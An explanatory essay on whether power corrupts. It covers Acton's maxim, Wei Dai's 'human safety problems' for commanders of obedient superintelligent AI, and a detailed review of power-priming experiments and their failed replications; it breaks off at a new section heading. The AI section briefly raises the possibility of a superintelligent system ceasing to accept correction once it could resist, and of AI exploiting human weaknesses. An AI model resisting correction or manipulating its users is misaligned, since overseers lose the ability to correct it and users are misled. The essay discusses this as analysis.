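# Does Power Corrupt, and Would Human Restraint Survive Command of Superintelligent AI?

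## What is being asked when people ask whether power corrupts?

The claim that power corrupts means that people who gain control over others tend to treat them worse because of it. The idea is old in political thought and helps explain why governments have fixed terms of office and independent courts. Psychologists have looked for the effect in laboratories, anthropologists have studied how small societies restrained bullies, and historians have many kings and dictators to debate. People who work on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question too, because they think AI could give a handful of people more control over everyone else than any ruler has ever had.

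*Power* is control over outcomes that other people care about, when those people don't have equal control in return. A landlord in a town with no spare housing has power over the tenants, but two traders who can each walk away from a deal have very little over each other. *Restraint* is anything within a person, such as empathy, guilt or moral conviction, that keeps them from using power at others' expense. A *check* is anything outside the person that does the same, such as punishment, rivals, the law or the need for other people's help.

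Behaviour alone rarely shows whether restraint or a check is at work. A shopkeeper may give a blind customer the right change because cheating would shame her, or because the customer's son is watching. These motives would lead her to act differently only when the son is absent.

### Acton's letter

The famous wording comes from a letter written in April 1887 by Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian and Liberal politician. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed. The *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887) records their disagreement over how historians should judge dead popes and kings. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, and Acton could not reconcile this with the Inquisition, which popes had founded and given its own tribunal, officials and laws. Creighton had also asked his readers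 not to look down on people in authority from a "pinnacle of conscious rectitude".

Acton wrote that if historians were to presume anything about holders of power, they should presume wrongdoing, and more strongly as the power grew. Nobody had been able to put these men on trial, so he held that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility". His next sentence became famous: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

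So the sentence began as advice about the burden of proof. Acton supported it with notorious cases, among them the story that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. Such cases can show that rulers do terrible things, but not how often they do them or whether ruling was the cause.

Acton wanted to make no allowance for rulers, and even for that purpose his maxim does not work very well. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a passage that the online library Eliohs reproduces, pointed out that the maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one. If power corrupted a king, he is partly its victim, and a fair judge would make some allowance for him.

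In his next sentence, he wrote that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence, and still more so once authority has added its own corruption. He was making one claim about what such men are like without office and another about what office adds. The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib (2013), found this line more striking than the famous one. He connected it with Friedrich Hayek's chapter on why the worst get on top, reasoning that if the public thinks an office makes its holder respectable, the office will appeal to people who want to get away with things. One of his readers objected that Acton was criticizing only the notion that offices excuse what their holders do, not the offices themselves. The objection seems right as a reading of the letter, though Henderson's point about who wants the job still holds without Acton's support.

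Creighton replied four days later that the rulers in his books were men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power, trammeled by holding a representative position". He had treated Sixtus IV's approval of the Spanish Inquisition as official routine, since refusing would have required the pope to announce a new principle. He conceded this case to Acton ("I think he knew better"), but kept his general point that a person who acts for an institution is in a different position from one who acts for private gain.

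He also came close to distinguishing restraint from a check. He asked whether tolerance is a virtue in the person who shows it or only a recognition of "a necessity arising from an equilibrium of parties". He suspected it was usually the latter, and he was not quite sure how certain liberals he knew would treat him if they were ever in a majority.

### Four claims in one sentence

Between them, the two men had raised most of what people now mean when they repeat the maxim. Power may change people, attract bad people, or reveal what people already were, or the position may force whoever holds it to act badly. An invented example shows why each possibility needs its own evidence.

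Suppose a dry valley has one reservoir, and the farmers appoint a neighbour, Ana, to decide who gets water. Three years later, only her cousins' fields are green.

Perhaps running the reservoir changed her. The valley could test this by choosing its managers by lot and, some years later, comparing the winners of the draw with the losers. Choosing by lot makes the two groups alike at the start.

Perhaps Ana sought the post because she wanted water for her family, while fairer neighbours never thought of standing. To test this, researchers would need to compare the candidates, before any of them takes the job, with farmers who did not apply. Comparing sitting managers with ordinary farmers is easier, but it would show the same gap whether the job made people less fair or attracted people who were already less fair. Researchers call a gap a selection effect when it comes from who gets power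 rather than from what power does to them.

Or perhaps Ana had always put her cousins first and had never had anything worth giving them. Drawing lots does not settle this, because a winner who can finally act on old preferences will also behave differently from a loser. A record of what each farmer cared about beforehand would help. If power reveals existing preferences, that record should predict what each farmer does with the water, and the generous ones should manage it generously. A fair number of them should manage it selfishly if power changes people for the worse.

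The last possibility is that the cousins control the votes that keep Ana in her job, and that any manager who shared the water fairly would lose the job by spring. One could test this by keeping Ana as manager, ending the cousins' control over those votes, and seeing whether the fields then get fairer shares of water.

All four could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If the valley fears ambitious candidates, it can draw lots. If it thinks power reveals character, it can examine candidates' character before appointing anyone. Neither precaution helps much if controlling the valve changes whoever does it. If the cousins are the problem, giving Ana the job for life might make her fairer. Laboratory experiments mostly assign people brief power at random, so they can help test whether power changes people or reveals their character, but they cannot show who seeks power.

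### Someone whom a superintelligent AI obeys

Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from physics to military planning to persuasion. Nobody has built it yet. Obedient AI is AI designed to follow a person's instructions rather than act on moral values of its own. The commander is the person, or one of the few people, whose instructions a superintelligent AI obeys. If such a system can design weapons, run factories and outthink any opponent, the commander can do those things by asking.

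Engineers have reason to want AI that accepts human direction, because a machine that nobody can correct or switch off is dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a *corrigible* system, which defers to legitimate authority, from a *submissive* one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It describes building a corrigible system that keeps ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem. The risk from a bad commander is greatest with a submissive system, but a legitimate commander who goes bad later would be a problem for a corrigible system too, unless those ethical limits held.

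It is also uncertain whether anyone can make a superintelligent system reliably obedient. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system would keep accepting correction once it could resist. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) points out that even a system that follows instructions may produce bad results when circumstances change or consequences come late. Much AI safety research addresses these problems. The question about power assumes that someone has solved them and that the machine does what its commander means, so it concerns only what the commander will ask for.

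Some writers find this prospect about as alarming as disobedience. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, warns that AI of this kind could let its operators, whoever they are, choose the values that shape the world indefinitely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, raises a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to wield it.

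### Human safety problems

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written about AI risk for years, restated the old suspicion of rulers in machine learning terms. He argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, which he called human safety problems, and that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. Safety research often makes that assumption and treats only the machine as needing to be fixed.

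The main comparison is with *distributional shift*, in which a machine-learning system is used in situations unlike the examples it was trained on. Its makers usually test it on examples similar to those in its training, so good results are weak evidence of how it will handle something unfamiliar. The entry *Human safety problem* on Issawiki, a wiki with notes on AI safety, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its work in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. People's moral habits also form in particular surroundings, mostly among others who can answer back. On this view, a decent person has, in a phrase the wiki quotes, "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs", and those tests did not include command of a superintelligent AI.

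Dai thought that even a well-behaved AI could take people outside the tested range. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might also find pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Here he borrowed another idea from machine learning, the *adversarial example*, which is an input that exploits a weakness in a system to make it misjudge, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier badly mislabels. An AI that searches for whatever its user likes best may, with no ill intent, end up searching for inputs that exploit human weaknesses in the same way. Other people's AIs could do this on purpose.

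How bad this is depends on how narrow the safe range is. Dai once thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which turn up in rare cases. He later came to think that people probably behave sensibly only within a small range that is hard to define. A careful commander might avoid rare failures, but if Dai's later view is right, almost anyone in that position would be outside the safe range from the first day.

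An AI safety researcher replied that the comparison was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and such reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Dai allowed that it might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but he expected it to fail often in the short run. He offered cults and Nazism as cases where mere humans had already got past this safeguard. Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong if the values themselves are the standard. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought that a preference produced by randomly extending old values to an alien situation has a poor claim to be what someone really wants. If he is right, the idea that power reveals character is doubtful in extreme cases, because there may be no settled fact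 about what a person would want done with a galaxy.

The most useful disagreement was over whether to trust reflection or instinct. Dai had counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A reader felt that reflection can lead anywhere and that low-level instinct is what keeps it in check. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people would bring on a golden age, but still feel in their gut that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings, too, are learned from a narrow set of cases. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to be sentient, instinct would be little help in deciding whether the player may shut it down. Nor would it help much in deciding whether it matters that the player saved the game first but never means to resume it, or that a second copy with identical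 creatures is running on the same machine. Always refusing to shut the game down is not a safe answer either, since it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai granted that reflection goes wrong pretty often, and later suggested using instinct and reasoning to guard against each other's mistakes.

Each of them seems right about his own example. Mass killing is an old kind of wrong that people recognise by instinct, while the creatures in the game are new. A commander would face both kinds, and the reader's safeguard would help with the old kind only if the commander still felt revulsion when ordering a machine to kill far away and out of sight.

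All of this gives reason to look for a problem but doesn't show how large it is. Dai acknowledged this when he asked psychologists for evidence of "how much of a problem it really is". He also hasn't decided between two of the readings of Acton. His 2025 list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the entry "Power corrupts (or reveals)", with power over future space colonies and vast virtual environments as examples.

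A commander might also do great harm without being corrupted, by having values that other people do not share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is paperclips) that people's mistrust of an AI remaking the universe to its own taste extends to humans. The degree of mistrust is open to debate. Carlsmith sees the danger from AI as largely an intensified form of an old problem, the balance of power between agents who want different things.

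Losing that balance would remove the outside forces that can push a decent person into doing harm, as well as those that hold a bad one back. In the comments under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one reader called concentrated power "a force against morality". The reader argued that the head of an AI company who wanted to slow down would come under pressure from investors, lose the job, or lose to a competitor. Another commenter replied that the example supports the opposite conclusion, because the same person would be easier to persuade without investors or a market, and so with more concentrated power. A commander with nothing to fear from anyone would be free of both the pressures and the checks, so what happened next would depend on the commander's character and on how power affected it. The question is then whether restraint is enough when every check is gone.

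## Does power make people worse at seeing other points of view?

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. Restraint partly depends on it, because a manager who doesn't know that the new rota has wrecked someone's childcare won't feel guilty about it. If power dulled perspective-taking, even powerful people with good consciences could do a lot of harm without meaning to. Psychologists have run many experiments on this since the mid-2000s. The early results looked strong, but most later results have been weaker.

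### How psychologists study power

Researchers can't give people political power for an experiment, so they use substitutes. The most common is a power prime, a short task meant to make people feel powerful briefly. Usually some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and others write about a time when someone had power over them. Researchers assign the essays at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to be a selection effect. The method is inexpensive and quick, but it doesn't give participants control over anything the others want.

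Assigning people roles in an experiment comes closer to real power, because the power-holders control something their partners care about, though only until the session ends. Kanso, Hewstone and colleagues had people work in pairs on an attention task that won or lost them money. They randomly chose who would have power over how the pair shared its reward, who would be a subordinate, and who would be in a neutral group.

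Researchers can also measure the power or rank people already have, by asking how powerful they generally feel or by recording their social and economic position. Such rank is real and may have lasted for decades, but there may be a selection effect, since someone who reads faces well might win promotions because of it.

### The experiments of 2006

The best-known evidence comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), which reports four experiments that used primes and a study based on personality measures.

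In Experiment 1, participants wrote their essays and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A person can draw the E to read correctly from their own viewpoint, which makes it backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to an onlooker. Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009), an account from the business school where Galinsky then taught, reports that people who had recalled having power were three times as likely as the others to draw the E for themselves. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender and handedness. The task measures habit more than ability, since nobody asked the participants to consider an onlooker's view, and presumably they could all have done so if asked.

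Experiment 2a was about privileged knowledge, something the participant knows and another person doesn't. Participants imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mailed the friend: "About the restaurant, it was marvelous, just marvelous." Anyone who knew about the meal would take this as sarcasm, but the friend knew only what the message said. Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. A low rating suggests that the participant failed to allow for how little the friend knew.

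*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which later repeated this experiment, gives the original figures. Among the 42 undergraduates, those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.74, against 4.84 for those who had recalled being in someone else's power. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.77. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.77 means that, about 71% of the time, a randomly chosen person from the "powerful" group would expect the friend to detect more sarcasm than a randomly chosen person from the other group would. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.41.

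Experiment 2b also tested whether people allow for what others don't know, and the high-power group again did so less. In Experiment 3, participants looked at 24 photographs of faces and decided whether each showed happiness, sadness, fear or anger. People primed with power made more mistakes than people who had received no prime. In the study based on personality measures, people who scored higher on power scored lower on perspective-taking.

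Galinsky said leaders need both power and perspective-taking, as a car needs both an accelerator and a steering wheel. According to Kellogg Insight, the lapse in perspective-taking may be automatic, or it may help busy leaders save their attention for what matters most. The article recommends making leaders feel responsible for their subordinates, which would be a form of restraint, and holding leaders accountable, which is a check. So even on this account, the powerful could not rely on their good intentions alone.

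### What happened when others tried again

In Many Labs 3, teams at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada ran the same set of tasks. Ebersole and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether psychological effects vary over the academic semester, and they added an online sample for comparison. They retested ten earlier findings, including the restaurant e-mail from Experiment 2a, but not the letter E, Experiment 2b or the faces. They thank Galinsky and Ena Inesi, another of the original authors, among others, for advice on the design.

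This time 2,969 people took part. The average rating was 3.75 after recalling power and 3.80 after recalling powerlessness (d = 0.03, interval −0.04 to 0.10). In the terms used above, the 71% had become 51%. Only one of the 21 samples showed a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction, which could easily happen by chance with that many samples. People who wrote longer essays, and so perhaps took the prime more seriously, showed no larger effect than the others.

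The students may have been bored by half an hour of unrelated tasks, but they were attentive enough to show a very clear Stroop effect (people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour). However, the Stroop effect is very hard to get rid of, and several other findings in the batch also shrank or disappeared. The crowded session could therefore have weakened a delicate prime, though it would have had to weaken it almost to nothing.

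The original study's small size offers a simpler explanation. With 42 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.62 to be statistically significant by the usual test. An experiment that small can therefore report a significant effect only if the difference it measures is large. If journals prefer positive results, the small experiments they publish will tend to be those that overestimated the effect.

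In a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) directly replicated the letter E task in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. The online American sample leaned in the direction expected from the original study, but the other samples did not. The pooled odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

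An odds ratio compares the odds of drawing a self-facing E in the two groups, and 1 means no difference. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other drew a self-facing E, a threefold difference like the original one, the odds ratio would be about 3.9, or 0.26 with the groups reversed. Both numbers are well outside the interval, so the pooled result is hard to reconcile with an effect as big as the first one. It is still compatible with a modest effect in either direction, and it is much less precise than the e-mail result.

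Nobody seems to have tried to replicate the experiment with faces. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only one attempt for *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the Many Labs 3 study, and records it as a failure.

Two of the original authors replied with Derek Rucker, another psychologist who studies power. Galinsky, Rucker and Magee (2016), *Power and Perspective-Taking: A Critical Examination*, is a two-page commentary in the journal that had published Many Labs 3. Rucker and Galinsky also co-wrote a broader defence of the essay method, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, which proposes that the essay works when the memory comes easily. A first-year student who struggles to recall ever having power over anyone may finish the essay feeling less powerful than when she started.

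That suggestion is reasonable, and it could explain why an effect shrinks in a sample made up mostly of 19-year-olds. It explains less well why the average was so close to zero. For that to happen, nearly everyone would have had to find the memory hard to retrieve, or those who did would have had to move in the opposite direction by just enough to cancel out the rest. Essay length, a rough sign of how easily the memory came, made no difference.

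### Weaknesses of power primes

Another reason to be wary of primes is that some don't make people feel powerful. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, a study of how well people think they understand things, describes a pretest of a prime in which participants unscramble sentences. Afterwards, the high-power group rated its feelings of power at 4.46 on average, and the low-power group at 4.57. The researchers dropped the task and instead had people imagine either choosing a flatmate from a pile of applications or urgently needing a room themselves.

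Participants may also guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Asking them to write an essay about having power over someone makes that expectation fairly easy to guess. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) argue in *The problem of demand effects in power studies* for moving beyond power priming.

The hint can also come from the experimenter. An experimenter who knows which essay a participant wrote may treat the "powerful" participants a little differently without noticing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments in which Erin Heerey and Thandiwe Gilder tested this possibility using primes of social power. Their work suggests that experimenters' expectations could produce some of the effects that researchers have credited to the prime.

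Power primes have also replicated poorly outside research on perspective-taking. An earlier study had reported that feeling powerful makes people considerably better at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested 603 people and found little or no effect on motor skill (d = 0.09). Calin-Jageman also co-wrote this paper. These replications don't rule out an effect of power itself, but they do show that writing an essay about power is a weak and unreliable substitute for having it.

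### The missing neutral group

Even a perfectly reliable difference between the two essay groups would be hard to interpret. Suppose people who recall being powerful read 17 of the 24 faces correctly, and people who recall being powerless read 20. Power may have made the first group worse at reading faces. Or 17 may be what anybody would score on an ordinary day, and recalling a bad boss may have put the second group on the alert, since subordinates have good reason to watch faces. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers need a third group who write about something neutral, such as what they did yesterday.

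The table gives invented averages for four possible worlds.

| What is really going on | Powerful | Neutral | Powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power dulls people | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Powerlessness sharpens people | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Some of each | 17 | 18.5 | 20 |
| Being either above or below someone dulls people | 17 | 20 | 17 |

A study without the neutral group would produce the same two scores, 17 and 20, in each of the first three worlds, because only the neutral score differs between them. In the world on the bottom line, the same study would find no difference, and researchers might conclude that power has no effect, even though it lowers people's scores by three faces.

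In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) counted how often this problem arises in 399 studies from 153 articles in psychology, management and marketing. They found that 64.4% of the studies compared high power only with low power, while just 17% had high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Almost all the rest compared high power only with a neutral group. In the studies that compared only high and low power, researchers still credited the result to high power in more than half the cases, and to low power in about 6%.

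This matters because powerlessness is sometimes the cause. Earlier studies had linked high and low power to different patterns of activity in the two halves of the front of the brain. *Social power and frontal alpha asymmetry* added a neutral group and found that low power was associated with the difference. In the shared-reward experiment by Kanso and colleagues, however, power-holders put less effort into the task than both the subordinates and the neutral group, so the difference there seems to come from power.

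Of the 2006 experiments, the letter E and the restaurant e-mail compared only high with low power, so on their own they can't show which group was unusual. In the e-mail experiment, it may have been the powerless group. Students who recalled having power gave the e-mail an average rating of 3.74, almost exactly what both groups gave in Many Labs 3, while those who recalled being powerless gave it 4.84. Perhaps the powerless students were unusually considerate of what the friend knew. But each group had only about twenty people, so the difference may equally have been chance, and the Many Labs 3 students were tested years later.

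The possibility in the last row of the table also matters for the replications, since Many Labs 3 had no neutral group either. Schaerer and colleagues think that unequal relationships can make both sides more calculating, because each wants something from the other. In their own experiments, people low in power took less action than people high in power, but the two groups were equally inclined to treat others as instruments. So thinking about either having or lacking power may make people worse at taking another's perspective. That would be a new claim, though, and would not support the original claim that the powerful do worse than the powerless.

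### Does the brain of a powerful person respond less to others?

Some researchers have looked for firmer evidence in the brain. When a person watches somebody else move, the brain areas that would produce the same movement often become slightly more active, an effect called motor resonance. To measure it, researchers hold a magnetic coil over the participant's scalp, above the hand area of the motor cortex. A brief pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and electrodes on the skin record its size. If the twitch is bigger while the participant watches a moving hand than while they look at a plain cross, watching has made the pathway from brain to hand more excitable.

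*Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) combined this with the essay prime. One group wrote about having power, one about being in someone else's power, and a neutral group about the previous day. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group. The main comparison is between these two extremes, not with the neutral group.

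The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* presents this as a sign that feeling powerful can impede the brain's "empathic functioning". That is a much broader claim than a twitch in the hand can support. Empathy involves grasping what another person feels and, in the ordinary sense of the word, caring about it, and the size of the twitch measures neither. A nurse can feel deeply for a patient who is lying still, with no movement for her motor cortex to echo.

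Motor resonance and empathy may be connected in some circumstances. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* describes an experiment in which 35 people watched various hand movements. Those with higher scores for emotional empathy showed more resonance, but only when the hand was reaching to grasp towards another person. Watching a hand take hold of an object produced no resonance. Squeezing a rubber ball looks more like taking hold of an object than reaching towards a person, so it seems a poor test of empathy.

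Later work on power and resonance is mixed. Farwaha and Obhi (2019), in *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, compared "leaders", who have more followers than accounts they follow, with "followers", who follow more accounts than follow them. Watching the ball-squeezing made the followers' twitches 13.9% bigger on average and the leaders' 26.2% smaller. The difference was large, but it came from 27 people after exclusions, and they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Farwaha and Obhi also recorded from only one muscle. Without a second muscle not used in the squeeze, they could not show that the brain was echoing that particular movement, and they limited their claim accordingly.

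Another method measures automatic imitation. People tend to copy a finger movement they are watching, even when they are trying to do something else. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* reports five experiments in which neither social status nor power changed this tendency. Bayesian tests, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence, favoured no effect in all five.

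### Are people of higher rank worse at reading others?

Researchers have also studied whether people who actually hold higher positions, rather than being primed to feel powerful, read others less accurately. Judith Hall, a psychologist who studies nonverbal communication, and her colleagues pooled the available studies in a meta-analysis, *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception* (2015). It covered power, social status and dominant personality, and included the 2006 experiments.

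The original claim did not hold generally. On standard tests of interpersonal accuracy, people of higher socioeconomic status were better at inferring what others' expressions and gestures mean. People whom experimenters put in a higher position were better at remembering what others had said. Having a dominant personality made no overall difference, but people who were dominant in an empathic, responsible way were more accurate, and those who were dominant in an egoistic, aggressive way were less accurate.

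The result for socioeconomic status cannot show that rank improves people's performance, because wealthier people have usually had more schooling and more practice at taking tests. The result for personality fits the idea that power reveals differences that were already there. But a dominant personality is not the same as power, and a correlation does not show which came first.

Hall and colleagues found one result that favours the original claim. In live interactions, people whom experimenters had put in the higher position read the other person's cues less accurately. The researchers thought that methodological problems put this result in doubt. Accuracy in live conversation is hard to score fairly because it depends on both people. An employee who hides her irritation will make her boss look unperceptive, even if the boss is paying close attention. That makes the boss's skill hard to measure,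 but in real life it hardly matters to the employee why her boss misses her irritation, because the boss doesn't find out about it either way.

### How much of the original claim stands

The evidence is now strongly against the idea that briefly recalling a time when they had power makes people much worse at allowing for what others don't know. A small effect is still possible in the letter E task. The finding about faces has had no comparable test, but the pooled evidence on rank gives little reason to expect that higher-ranking people are generally worse at reading emotions.

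Newer work has done little to revive the claim. FORRT's entry on *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* records a 2025 replication of a 2011 study on empathic concern. The team set its sample size in advance, tested 265 people, and found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless groups. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, a 2026 study, still uses the old design, in which one group writes about controlling others and another about being controlled, to test whether power lowers empathy. Comparing only these two groups cannot show whether power lowers empathy or powerlessness raises it.

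Real power may still make people worse at perspective-taking. The primes last for minutes, and nobody knows how well they stand in for years in office. Discover's *Power Doesn't Cause Brain Damage*, a critique of a magazine article about the damage power does, notes that the effects might become permanent in people who hold power for a long time, or might wear off as people get used to it. Writing an essay in an experiment also can't reproduce the effect of other people adjusting to a president over twenty years.

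Power might make people less able to see another point of view, or only less likely to try. The faces test measures something close to ability, while the letter on the forehead measures what people do unprompted. The second may matter more in a ruler, whom few people are in a position to prompt. If the problem is habit, a powerful person who wanted to correct it could do so by asking others for their views, but wanting to would not be enough if the problem is ability. The experiments so far are too weak to show which of these power affects, if either.

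Seeing other people's points of view can help the powerful restrain themselves, but it does not ensure that they will. A good swindler knows exactly what his victim believes and hopes for, and an interrogator may be very quick to recognise fear. A ruler could understand his subjects perfectly and use the knowledge against them. The failure of these experiments therefore does not show that powerful people treat others well. If the experiments had succeeded, they would have explained only the harm that people do because they do not notice what others think or feel.

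## Does power make people act more freely and more selfishly?

A person may understand what someone else wants and still take that person's share, so psychologists who study power also look for disinhibition, which means acting on impulses or goals with less regard for norms, risks or other people. The usual explanation for why power would cause disinhibition is a theory published by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson in 2003. *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior* (Schaerer, Lee and colleagues, 2018) credits that theory and the essay prime, which appeared the same year, with starting the boom in research on power.

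### Approach and inhibition

The theory builds on an older idea that the brain regulates behaviour through two systems. The approach system responds to rewards by moving a person towards them, and the inhibition system responds to threats by making a person stop, worry and check what is going on. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson argued that power strengthens approach and weakens inhibition, because it brings rewards and leaves fewer people able to punish or obstruct its holder, and that lacking power does the reverse. If a radio is annoying everyone in a restaurant kitchen, for example, the theory suggests that the head chef is more likely to change the station, while the dishwasher is more likely to hesitate and consider whose radio it is.

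Several testable predictions follow. Powerful people should be in better moods, notice rewards more readily and judge others more quickly. They should act sooner, show more of their own personality in what they do, treat other people more as means to their own ends, and break more social norms. People without power should feel worse, watch for threats, think more carefully and hold back. The effects of power should be weaker when its holders might lose their position or have to answer for what they do.

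Some of this is unsurprising. A chef whom the owner can't fire has less reason to be careful because a check is missing. The bolder claim is that people with power also act more freely where their power is irrelevant, so the same chef would be quicker to change the radio at someone else's party.

Inhibition holds back kind impulses as well as greedy ones, so if the theory is right, power could do good or harm depending on what a person had been holding back. For example, a new employee who sees a colleague crying may worry about intruding, while the boss walks over and asks what is wrong.

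### Cards, a fan and a dull task

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, tested whether the effect carries over. In their first experiment, 32 students and university staff expected to build a Lego model in small groups. The experimenters told one person in each group that a leadership questionnaire had shown them to be the best manager, although they had assigned the roles at random. The manager was going to direct the work, evaluate the builders in private and decide how to divide a $15 bonus.

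Before any building began, everyone played a single hand of blackjack on a computer. They held 16 and the dealer was showing a 10, a bad position in which taking another card slightly improves the odds but may lose the hand at once. Twelve of the 13 managers took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and 10 of another 17 people who had no role. Many studies of power lack this third group, and its results suggest that power made the managers bolder rather than that subordination made the others timid.

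In the second experiment, each student completed the essay prime and then sat in a room where a fan was blowing straight at them. Nobody had said whether they could touch it. Of the 26 students in the high-power group, 18 moved the fan, turned it off or unplugged it, compared with 14 of the 33 in the low-power group.

The third experiment is more relevant to selfishness. Some participants decided whether to take from a shared fund, and others decided whether to give to one. People who had recalled having power acted more in both cases than the low-power and control groups. Because taking and giving have opposite effects on everyone else, power seems to have made people more ready to act in general rather than greedier.

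The blackjack and fan results are fragile. In each experiment, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test if one more person in the high-power group had done nothing. The managers had also just heard that they were the best suited to lead, and a compliment may also make people bold.

Five years later, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues studied resistance to social pressure in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*. They gave 45 students a deliberately dull task, making sentences out of jumbled words, and asked them to rate it out of 11. Most of the students wrote their ratings on a sheet that already showed ten fake ratings, supposedly from earlier participants, with an average of 9.75.

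Students who wrote no essay rated the task 8.56 on average when the sheet was blank and 9.59 when it showed others' praise. Among students who saw the praise after writing an essay, those who had recalled lacking power rated the task 9.55, while those who had recalled having power rated it 8.68, close to the blank-sheet rating. The two groups without an essay make this experiment more informative than most of its kind, but each of the four groups had only about ten people.

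In another of their experiments, 75 students drew a creature from a distant planet. Among those who had recalled lacking power, 37% drew wings if they had first seen a picture of a winged alien, and none did if they hadn't. Among those who had recalled having power, the picture made almost no difference (11% drew wings after seeing it and 10% without seeing it).

Ignoring other people's opinions could help a minister refuse to join in a lie, but it could also lead a president to dismiss generals who all say that the war is lost. Other people's disapproval mildly restrains nearly everyone, and if these experiments are right, power weakens that restraint even when those people are still free to disapprove.

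But most of these experiments relied on primes, which may not make people feel much power. In Cusack and colleagues' first golf experiment, some people wrote about having power over someone and others wrote about an ordinary encounter from the day before. Independent readers could easily tell the two kinds of essay apart. But when participants rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, there was no clear difference between the groups, which averaged 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5. In the second experiment the difference was clear, at 3.94 to 3.23, so the prime sometimes works.

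### The story of the extra cookie

The best-known evidence that power makes people greedy is a story about cookies. In the version the writer Michael Lewis told in a graduation speech, researchers put three students in a room to discuss a problem and arbitrarily named one of them the leader. After half an hour, somebody brought in a plate of four cookies. Each student ate one, and then the leader took the last, chewing with an open mouth and dropping crumbs. Gizmodo's *Cookie-Based Research Suggests Powerful People Are Sloppier Eaters* also gives the number of cookies as four, but its *Being the Boss Means Getting The (Second To) Last Cookie* gives it as five.

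*Is the story of the fourth cookie true* (Johnson, 2021) is a question posted to an online forum. The replies trace the story to an experiment by Dan Ward and Keltner, who never published it. Keltner and his co-authors cited it in their 2003 theory paper as a 1998 manuscript. Ward had the details, Keltner lost contact with him, and the original data are gone. Keltner has sometimes remembered four cookies and sometimes five. A graph in the 2003 paper shows the powerful men eating fewer cookies than the powerless men, which contradicts the paper's description of the result.

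So the experiment probably took place, but nobody can check what happened in it. *Legitimacy Crisis?* describes a later experiment in which the experimenters offered three cookies to two people. Two readers quote its figures in comments under Johnson's question. On average, the people with power ate 1.03 cookies and the people without it ate 0.68. When the experimenters gave no reason for putting one person in charge, the averages were 1.27 and 0.45. When they gave a reason, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence of disinhibition, but it is weaker than the story, because the effect seems to depend on giving people power without telling them why.

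### Guesswork, selection and fraud

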